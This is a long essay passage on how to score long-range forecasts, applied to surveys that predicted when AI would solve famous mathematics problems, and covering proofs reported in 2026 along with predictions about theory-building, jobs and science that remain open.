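If the survey's curve is roughly approximated by a constant hazard with a 27-year median, the chance that the milestone arrives within three years is 1 − 0.5^(3/27), or about 7%. The actual curve may have given the early years a higher or lower probability, because it averaged the forecasts of people who expected the milestone soon with those of people who expected it very late.

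Suppose another forecaster had given a median of five years in October 2023, also with a constant hazard. That forecaster would have given the milestone a 1 − 0.5^(3/5), or about 34%, chance of arriving within three years. This is 4.6 times the probability the 27-year forecaster gave, and the milestone did arrive. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now place 82% of their trust in the five-year forecaster. A reader who had started at only 10% should now be at 34%, and could still reasonably prefer the longer forecast.

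The table gives the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

| | 27-year median | Five-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within three years | 7.4% | 34.0% |
| Brier score if it arrives | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic score if it arrives | 2.60 | 1.08 |
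| Logarithmic score if it doesn't | 0.08 | 0.42 |

When the milestone arrives, the logarithmic scores differ by 1.52, the logarithm of 4.6, so this rule measures the weight of the evidence directly. It also penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, the Brier score is 1 but the logarithmic score is infinite.

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected Brier score is

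(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Some rules that look sensible lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 7% would expect to do best by saying 0%.

The score also depends on the deadline. The 27-year forecaster gave the milestone a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2050, which now scores 0.25, the same as a coin flip. The five-year forecaster gave it almost 98%, which scores close to zero. Statisticians can avoid choosing a deadline by adding up the Brier scores for every possible deadline, which gives the continuous ranked probability score, measured in years. A forecaster who names one date with complete certainty scores the number of years by which the date was wrong, so a flat prediction of 2050 would score 24. On this measure,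 the 27-year forecaster scores 16.7 and the five-year forecaster 1.7.

The median forecast was probably poor, but less so than the 24-year gap suggests.

The survey also did slightly worse than a simple base rate. A forecast based only on Perelman's solution since 2000 would have given an 11.5% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved within three years, for a Brier score of 0.78 against the survey's 0.86. The comparison is a little unfair to the survey, because the base rate covers solutions by people as well as by AI.

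### One surprise or eight?

Some events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance will happen, so one early arrival can't show bad calibration. Ten independent forecasts of 7% would be a better test, since three or more of the events would happen only about 3% of the time if the forecaster were well calibrated.

The mathematics of 2025 and 2026 may look like a test of this kind. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and solved the whole Putnam paper, then settled or helped to settle the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis, the matrix multiplication exponent and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. If a forecaster had given each of these eight results a 7% chance, and they were independent, the chance of all eight would have been about one in a billion.

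The eight events were far from independent. Suppose the forecaster had thought there was a 7% chance that AI would quickly become very good at proofs, and that all eight events would happen if it did and none would if it didn't. The chance of all eight happening is then 7%, and together they count as one surprise.

The truth lies somewhere in between, and a standard formula shows how much difference it makes. If every pair of forecast errors has correlation ρ, then the average of *n* errors is as variable as the average of

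*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With eight results and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. Adding more results of the same kind barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

The same correlation would have made forecasters look more skilled than the evidence showed if AI had stalled. Someone who gave each of the eight milestones a 7% chance would have looked right eight times, again based on only about two independent tests. Forecasts from unrelated fields provide more independent evidence, so it matters that the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected laundry-folding robots too early.

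Even in 2050, nobody will be able to score the survey's respondents individually, because each answered questions about only four tasks, which is too few to tell good calibration from luck.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

New long-range forecasts take decades to resolve, but researchers can study old ones instead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them.

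Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise, but there is no reliable data to check them against. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the true number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

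Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. Baselines, such as a simple trend or a poll of educated people, are just as rare. They would show how hard the questions were, since anyone could have predicted some outcomes, such as the world's population staying above five billion.

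Muehlhauser found that most forecasting exercises came with no plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Even where one method did better than another, the studies were seldom designed to show why. Finally, he wanted to know how far to trust forecasts about research grants, and the record of predictions on subjects such as the fuel efficiency of cars may not apply.

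The surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these faults because they recorded probabilities and repeated many of the same questions years apart. Their wording is still loose, and relevance is still a problem, because accurate forecasts of when AI will write songs would be little evidence of accuracy about when it will build mathematical theories.

Muehlhauser thought two projects led by Philip Tetlock came closest to what he was looking for. But most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, which produced the superforecasters, looked only one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, included forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, but few of those had come due when he published its results in 2005.

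### Were the futurists so bad?

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, took a more optimistic view. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether a poor record was a reason to ignore forecasts about advanced AI. He asked Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their fiction and not for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

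| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share right, leaving out the unclear ones | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did much worse, especially on the hard questions, where he got one right and 16 wrong.

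Karnofsky calls the three "mediocre" overall, but not hopeless. He adds that today's AI forecasters should do better because they put in far more work, weigh arguments against each other and state probabilities.

However, the hit rates are less reliable than they look. Leaving out near misses raises all three, as the last column shows. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb used the writer's average horizon. Across all three writers, only 18 predictions were difficult, about technology, clearly dated, and clearly right or wrong. Eleven of the 18 came true, which is a good result but from a very small sample, and it drops to 11 out of 25 if the unclear ones are included.

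A hit rate also rewards people for predicting every outcome. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of his predictions had to be right. Under a scoring rule, he would have had to choose one or divide his confidence between the two.

Karnofsky's most useful point is that overconfident forecasts can still be informative. About 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* came true. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95% confident, which would make them grossly overconfident. At 95% confidence, a 45% hit rate gives an average Brier score of about 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 from assigning every forecast a 50% chance. Had they assigned each forecast 45% instead, they would also have scored about 0.25. To show skill, they would have needed to know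 which of their forecasts were more likely to come true.

His argument from effort is weaker. Extra work improves a forecast only if it improves the estimate of whatever determines the date. If the answer in a report of hundreds of pages depends mainly on its author's guess about the future price of computing, the forecast is about as reliable as that guess, though a carefully worded probability can hide this.

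The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record suggests that forecasts are less accurate over longer horizons. According to Karnofsky's summary of two scoring projects, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, while his predictions from the same year for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Better evidence came in 2022, when Tetlock's 25-year forecasts came due. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including successful secessions.

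Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear proliferation and national borders because both change slowly enough to give forecasters a chance of being right, but often enough that nobody could score well by always predicting no change. They left out countries such as Iceland, which nobody expected to build a bomb. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

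The table shows average Brier scores. One baseline always predicts no change, and the other always predicts the actual frequency of change, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always "no change" | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
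| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

In forecasts 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and everyone's errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the steps to a bomb follow from well-understood engineering, while nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a country will split.

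So people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead with real skill. That is worth knowing, because some sceptics had called it impossible.

How far this finding applies to AI is unclear. All the nuclear changes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan tested its weapons right after India did. Pakistan's tests alone settled five of the ten forecasts that ended in a change, because the forecast periods overlapped and the tests fell within several of them. The statistical analysis treated every combination of country and period as a separate observation, so it overstates how certain the specialists' advantage is.

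The forecasters also spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%. They gave 0% in 65% of their answers, which keeps the average Brier scores low because most of the events never happened. These averages are therefore not comparable with the survey's 0.86, which is the score for a single event that did happen.

The bigger difference is that the study left out anything that changes quickly, and AI's ability in mathematics changed faster between 2023 and 2026 than any border in the sample. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when events suddenly speed up, and warn that the best forecasters may be more exposed to this.

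In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73, and the gap on the logarithmic rule would have been large. With only one outcome to judge by, nobody can say whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. The researchers who gave AI mathematics little chance before 2026 made a similar forecast, but in their case the unlikely event happened.

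### What can replace the waiting?

The simplest substitute is to score the same people on shorter-range questions. Tetlock and colleagues found some support for this, since the nuclear specialists were more accurate in the early years and their accuracy then fell more slowly. On AI, however, participants in the 2022 tournament showed almost no link between short-range accuracy and their views about 2100.

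Checking each year whether the milestone has been reached doesn't help much either, because a year without a solution is weak evidence. With a constant hazard, a five-year median implies a 13% chance each year and a 27-year median implies 2.5%, so each year without a solution favours the longer forecast by only 1.12 to 1. It would take about six such years to reach 2 to 1, and about twenty to reach 10 to 1. Forecasters therefore need intermediate milestones, and they need to say beforehand how each would change their forecast. Someone who thought in 2023 that a near-perfect score on the MATH benchmark would make a famous solution likely within a year could have written that down. Reaching the score would have tested their forecast of the score, and whether a solution followed within a year would have tested the connection they expected between the two.

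Another substitute is to check how a forecast changes over time. A forecaster who expects to give a higher probability next year should give it now. The 27-year forecaster, for example, gives a 50% chance of a solution by 2050. There is a 2.5% chance that the milestone arrives within the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%. Otherwise it falls to 48.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is still 50%. If a long series of revisions mostly goes one way, the forecaster has probably been slow to learn.

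Median dates need more care. If the chance of reaching a milestone is the same every year until it happens (a constant hazard), the median date moves a year later for each year that passes without it, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. A date that keeps moving earlier is more suspicious, because each time the news must have outweighed the effect of the years without the milestone.

The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Both changes were towards earlier dates, but two changes are too few to establish a pattern. The 13-year change followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a sensible forecaster should make a large revision after surprising news. Each survey also questioned a mostly different set of people.

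The forecasts for individual tasks provide a little more evidence of a drift. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 the median dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average move of one year. If each task had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The same news about chatbots affected many of these forecasts, so the evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests.

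The test for drift can show that forecasters fail to use what they know, but passing it doesn't show that they know enough to be accurate. For example, someone who says 50% every year until the deadline, whatever happens, passes the test but provides no information.

Reciprocal scoring, the most unusual substitute, doesn't use the outcome at all. The organizers divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

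Forecasters who are scored on how closely they match one another can settle on an answer that isn't their best estimate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three such forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, none of them gains by changing. But if everybody knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, the only safe answer is the one that person will reach.

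Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to an ordinary proper scoring rule, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In a second study, two groups of superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and their estimates largely agreed.

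This shows that the method can make people try as hard as a real score would, but not that trying hard is enough for a question about 2050. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for long-range scenarios but acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

Reciprocal scoring has a weakness that matters especially for AI. If both groups of forecasters make the same mistake, they will still earn excellent scores. In the 2025 LEAP survey, a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median probability given to a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. A typical member of either group would have scored almost perfectly under reciprocal scoring.

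The other weakness is private knowledge. A forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But this works only for facts that anyone might find. Companies keep the results of unreleased models secret, and 50 outsiders may have no chance of learning them. An employee who had seen such results in early 2026 would have lost points by using them.

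### Hindsight and remembered hits

Knowing how things turned out affects even careful graders of old predictions, because they have to imagine not knowing the answer to rate how bold a prediction was. In 1964 Clarke predicted that, perhaps within fifty years, people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location. Arb's scorers first rated this prediction as difficult and later lowered the rating. Karnofsky disagreed and thought it was more impressive than any of the predictions that kept the higher rating.

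Grades vary even more when forecasters grade themselves. Kurzweil has counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct on one list and 127 of 147 on another. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, outsiders rated 42% of his predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%.

People remember and repeat the predictions that came true, which adds a further bias. Suppose that in 2023 a hundred people had each picked a random year from 2024 to 2073 for when AI would first solve a famous problem. On average, two of them would have picked 2026, and journalists could easily have found and reported those two predictions.

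The same thing happens with one person who makes many bold claims. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten startling predictions and gets one right has an average Brier score of 0.73. Someone who gave the same predictions 10% each would score 0.09. The first person is far more likely to become famous for the correct prediction. Readers can tell whose forecasts to trust next time only if they have the full list of predictions, written down before the outcomes.

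Hindsight can also make an outcome look more inevitable than it was. To address this, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone slightly differently, for example with Iran acquiring a nuclear weapon by 2022, and found that the specialists kept their advantage.

OpenAI might not have tried Navier–Stokes that September if the rumour had not prompted it. Even without that attempt, the 2050 median would have been 24 years late, because the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May also fits the survey's wording.

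## Which predictions for 2050 are still open

AI has already reached some milestones that forecasters had placed around 2050. Four Millennium problems remain open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills mass gap. So do the broader predictions that AI will pose the questions that shape a field, build new theory, or do a mathematician's whole job.

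The Riemann proof changed expectations about the four problems within days. P versus NP concerns whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Before the proof, a real-money prediction market gave a 5% chance that somebody would settle it before 2028. A week later the price was above 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but thinks that 5% was too low and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are still too low.

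Base rates can't settle whether all four problems will be solved by the end of 2050, because the result depends on which period's rate is used. Before 2024, there was one solution in 147 problem-years. At that rate, each problem has a 15% chance of being solved by the end of 2050, and the chance that all four are solved is about one in 2,000 if they are independent. At the 2026 rate of more than 33% a year, it is close to certain that all four will be solved by then.

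### Questions and theories

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that he had not seen AI make an interesting new definition, ask a question that showed taste, or develop a theory or technique of its own. He said that seeing one of these would convince him that AI was close to doing high-quality research.

There is still little evidence of AI asking such questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that AI systems had in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help. But a conjecture that a system settles almost immediately doesn't direct other people's work. In comments that Alon and colleagues published with the unit distance proof in May, Litt observed that the best autonomous results came from systems searching through lists of problems people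 had already posed. Human mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply.

The Riemann proof is the best test so far of the predictions about theory. Litt had guessed in January that a proof would need objects and theories that did not yet exist. He also thought mathematicians knew roughly what it should look like, because André Weil had proved an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems, but some of Weil's steps make no sense for whole numbers. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes the new argument as descended from Sergei Stepanov's different proof of that analogue. Litt was therefore right about where a proof might come from.

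It is harder to say whether this needed new theory. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks the real lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign of this. If he is right, he and Claude found a proof without the theory that would make it natural, and someone still has to develop that theory.

Mathematicians have started on this, mostly with AI's help. McBurnett reports that by the end of November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the code, cutting it from 17 million lines to about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a 265-page explanation, written by three AI systems at his direction. The company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems that the company has not formalized.

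The original is also shorter than Alpöge first claimed. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages a joke, and that the written version has about 60,000. A referee reading ten pages a day would need 16 years instead of 68.

Terence Tao considers finding the right proof of a result, rather than the first one, the most valuable part of the process. McBurnett quotes him as calling AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", since it tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush past the interesting ones. AI is already helping people digest proofs, but shortening a proof is different from building a new theory. If mathematicians adopted an AI's definitions for other purposes, that would be a sign that it had built one.

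### Gowers's bet against a plateau

In May 2026 the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers bet that AI's progress in mathematics would not plateau soon. He expected AI to soon solve many problems that people would find "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". He assumed the cost of a given ability would keep falling.

His reasoning, which he published with Alon and colleagues, starts from a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the list takes *k* bits, or yes-or-no choices, an expert without it could try all 2ᵏ possible lists. Gowers therefore suggests a difficulty of roughly

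2ᵏ + *t*,

where *t* is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof from the hints. He adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length.

On this measure, making more attempts alone helps AI surprisingly little. Making a thousand times as many attempts as a person can would reduce the hints a system needs by only about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To find a proof that needs a much longer list of hints, the system must be better at choosing what to try.

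Gowers guessed that the unit distance disproof needed only a short list of hints. "Look for a counterexample" is one bit of information, and "generalize the standard construction" is advice that mathematicians use all the time. An earlier proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz about how many different distances a set of points must have would have needed a much longer list, because it used several unexpected ideas. So AI may have had an advantage only on a certain style of problem. Gowers doubted that this limit would last, because he saw no obvious sign that AI searched for hints less efficiently than people do.

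The Riemann proof supports Gowers's bet, since hardly anyone would say the problem was easier than it looked. The evidence is imperfect because Alpöge supplied some of the hints himself when he chose which two ideas to combine. Gowers also guessed, in a footnote, that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, and that prediction is still open.

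### Tao's thousands of conjectures

In 2025, Tao gave timeframes for two predictions in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. He expected AI to work through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures within a few years, perhaps including a few high-profile ones. He also thought that in 20 or 30 years, AI might be able to write the kind of paper mathematicians typically wrote in 2025.

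OpenAI's October release and the papers that Jin and colleagues surveyed add up to several hundred new solutions in 2026, so the first prediction will probably come true well before 2030.

The second prediction has a date range of 2045 to 2055, and it has partly come true already, since most of the October manuscripts came from a single prompt. But a typical paper also explains why its problem matters and how it relates to other work. The prediction includes no test for these explanations, so people could argue for years about when it came true.

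Tao was too cautious about the most famous problems. He thought standard techniques would probably not solve problems that dozens of mathematicians had already worked on for a long time, but a year later AI had been central to solving two of them.

Tao's attention has since moved from finding proofs to understanding them. *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports his April 2026 prediction that mathematicians would stop counting a "raw", "undigested" proof as a solution. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he said in a July lecture that mathematics was "very, very close" to a major result that people could verify but nobody could understand. This came true within four months. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked that proof as the least digested of three new AI-assisted results, according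 to Torres. The proof seems to have strengthened his view.

### Litt's argument for uneven ability

Litt gave more specific odds than most mathematicians. In his January interview, he gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved within ten years and predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problems by itself in that time. At a constant rate, a 15% chance over ten years means only about a 1.4% chance over the ten months it took to find a proof. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, his prediction about AI working alone failed after eight months.

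He had also bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at odds of three to one, that AI would not be writing papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by early 2030. To win, Besiroglu needs an AI that can do this regularly and autonomously, at about $100,000 a paper. The Navier–Stokes proof cost far too much to count toward the bet. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance proof to the *Annals* without hesitation, so at least one result has reached the journal's standard.

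By January, Litt thought the bet was a poor test of whether AI would surpass mathematicians. Some people publish in the *Annals* much more often than he does, but he proves theorems that they don't. In his view, mathematical ability has many dimensions, so a system can be excellent in some and weak in others for a long time. The leading models were also far more alike than mathematicians are, and tended to solve the same problems.

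Litt's example of this unevenness no longer holds. In January he found AI much weaker in number theory and algebraic geometry than in areas where it could run code to test ideas. By May he expected AI's effect on his field, then still small, to grow soon. The Riemann proof came in November, and Tao's first impression was that it draws on large parts of number theory and arithmetic geometry.

Another part of Litt's argument has held up better. Mathematicians get to know a new object over months by playing with examples, which he calls making friends with it. A model can read a paper about an object invented after the model was trained, but Litt thought it could not become that familiar with the object without further training. The Riemann proof doesn't test this, because the primes are the most familiar objects in number theory. A better test would be to give an AI a newly defined object and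 see whether it finds the questions that specialists later consider important.

### Will human mathematics survive?

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Geordie Williamson (2026) says he strongly believes that human mathematics "will survive and flourish", even though he expects AI systems to keep improving. Some colleagues told him that the big laboratories would soon lose interest in mathematics and that things would settle down, which he calls wishful thinking. The essay accompanies a lecture he gave in July, and he finished it in the autumn, before the Riemann proof.

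Williamson argues that mathematicians have for centuries used proof as a measure of understanding, which is hard to assess directly. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Proof and understanding began to separate in the 1970s, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four colour theorem. If mathematicians wanted understanding all along, a machine that produces unlimited proofs does not give them what they want, though he expects a painful change in how the profession rewards people. The Riemann proof is the kind of result he described.

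However, the prediction that mathematics will "survive and flourish" can hardly fail. Chess has flourished since computers became unbeatable, and mathematics could likewise flourish as a hobby. Mathematicians disagree about the stronger prediction that large numbers of people will still be paid to do mathematics in 2050.

Understanding AI interviewed two of the 2026 Fields Medallists in July. Jacob Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, was confident that AI would "very shortly" be better than professional mathematicians at what they currently do. He compared people who doubt that AI can build theories to those who said it would never do contest problems, and then that it would never do research. Yu Deng expected people to keep supplying the theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details, though he expected "technical details" to cover more of the work over time.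 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence fitted either outcome. Four months later, the evidence fits Tsimerman's view somewhat better, because the Riemann proof was much more than technical detail, but neither man's view depends on famous problems alone.

Litt has described an extreme case in which a library contains a proof of every theorem and has guides who can explain them all. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once. That is plausible, but they would be learning mathematics more than contributing to it, and governments might pay fewer of them to do that.

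In *After Math*, published in September, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) discuss the comparison with chess. They quote Tristan Buckmaster's comment on the Navier–Stokes result, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics. The Riemann proof did not persuade them that AI had done so. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that the Lean code is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand. By their definition, the code could still lead to a proof if explanations such as Rubinstein's succeed, and AI would then deserve much of the credit. By contrast, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember November 2026 as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them.

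### Does success in mathematics carry over?

After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. If he is right, progress in other sciences depends on how quickly and cheaply people can test an idea. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Field | Time to check a result | Need for laboratory work | Data to learn from |
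|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hours or days, with a formal proof | None | Practically unlimited, since a computer can grade any number of attempted proofs |
| Biology | Days to months for tests on molecules and cells, longer for animals | Most of the work | Plentiful for protein sequences, scarce for how whole organisms respond |
| Physics | Minutes for some calculations, decades for some theories | Little for devising a theory, a great deal for confirming it | Vast from existing instruments, none where no instrument can yet reach |
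| Medicine | Years for a large trial | Trials on patients | Many patient records, but few on new treatments |

Protein design is a useful comparison for mathematics because it is among the easiest parts of biology to test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which biologists usually do with specialized systems. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on the designs attached to all five intended targets. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

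That success rate is close to the one in eleven in OpenAI's October mathematics release, but failures are more expensive in biology. A computer can reject a bad formal proof at almost no cost, while somebody has to make and test each protein. Once a proof passes the checker, its truth needs no further testing, but a protein that attaches to its target is only a candidate drug. Researchers must still test whether it works in cells, animals and patients, and it can fail at every stage.

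Medicine shows how slow the last stage can be. A Swedish trial of AI support for breast-cancer screening began recruiting in 2021 and included about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain a difference of that size, so one of the trial's main questions still had no firm answer after nearly five years.

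In physics, confirming a prediction can take even longer. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists confirmed it in 2012, after building a 27-kilometre collider. An AI could have made the prediction much faster, but physicists would still have needed the collider to confirm it.

Suppose a research project takes five years, two for thinking and three for experiments. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over three years, so it finishes about 1.7 times as fast. The same speedup would shorten a five-year mathematics project with no experiments to about 18 days.

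AI might also reduce the need for experiments. If it chose them well enough to make half unnecessary, the same project would take about a year and a half. Robots could run experiments around the clock, and simulations could replace some of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that AI could replace a great deal of laboratory work where there is enough data and a clear test. Laboratories had spent five decades collecting more than 100,000 shapes, and a regular competition tested programs on shapes that nobody had yet published. Few biological problems have that much data and such a clear test.

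Success in mathematics should therefore shift forecasts most for fields where computers can check the results, such as software and parts of theoretical physics. Yudkowsky's main worry is that AI research is one of these fields. The mathematical results are a good reason to expect better candidates for drugs and treatments, but a much weaker reason to expect an approved treatment by a particular year.

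### Dates for professional work and Nobel-level discoveries

In April and May 2026, LEAP's organizers asked their panel about a much broader milestone, AI outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

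Both dates assume that AI reaches the milestone this century, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. A forecaster might give the milestone an 80% chance of happening this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is then 40%, so the forecaster's unconditional median is later than 2050.

Forecasts of when AI will master every occupation are later because the last occupation to be mastered sets the date. If AI had an independent 99% chance of mastering each of a hundred occupations by some year, the chance that it had mastered all of them would be only 37%. The chances are not independent, since one advance can help in many jobs, but the last few occupations could still delay the date by decades. The panel's forecast could therefore be right even if AI can do everything a mathematician does by 2030.

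In 2023, AI researchers also gave 2047 as the date for machines outperforming people at every task. That milestone covered physical work too, so it should have been harder to reach. The panel seems to have been more cautious than the researchers, even after two and a half more years of progress. Its members answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Those proofs are a reason to expect somewhat earlier dates now, though they are weak evidence about occupations in which nobody can quickly check the work.

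Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) covers a much shorter horizon. In August 2026, 91% of the Anthropic employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they must disagree mainly about how fast it will improve.

The 91% is the share of employees who expected the milestone, not the probability that it will happen. If every employee had thought it only 60% likely, all of them could still have answered yes. The employees have seen more of the newest systems than the public has, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company and, once there, have money and pride at stake.

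It may not be obvious by 2030 who was right. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the Riemann proof doesn't count directly. In the sciences, Nobel committees often wait decades to reward a discovery, so judges in 2030 would have to guess which recent results will deserve a prize. AI has already contributed to prize-winning work, since two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 chemistry prize. Whether a system could make such a discovery with little help is a separate question, which will depend on the same arguments about human input as the Navier–Stokes case.

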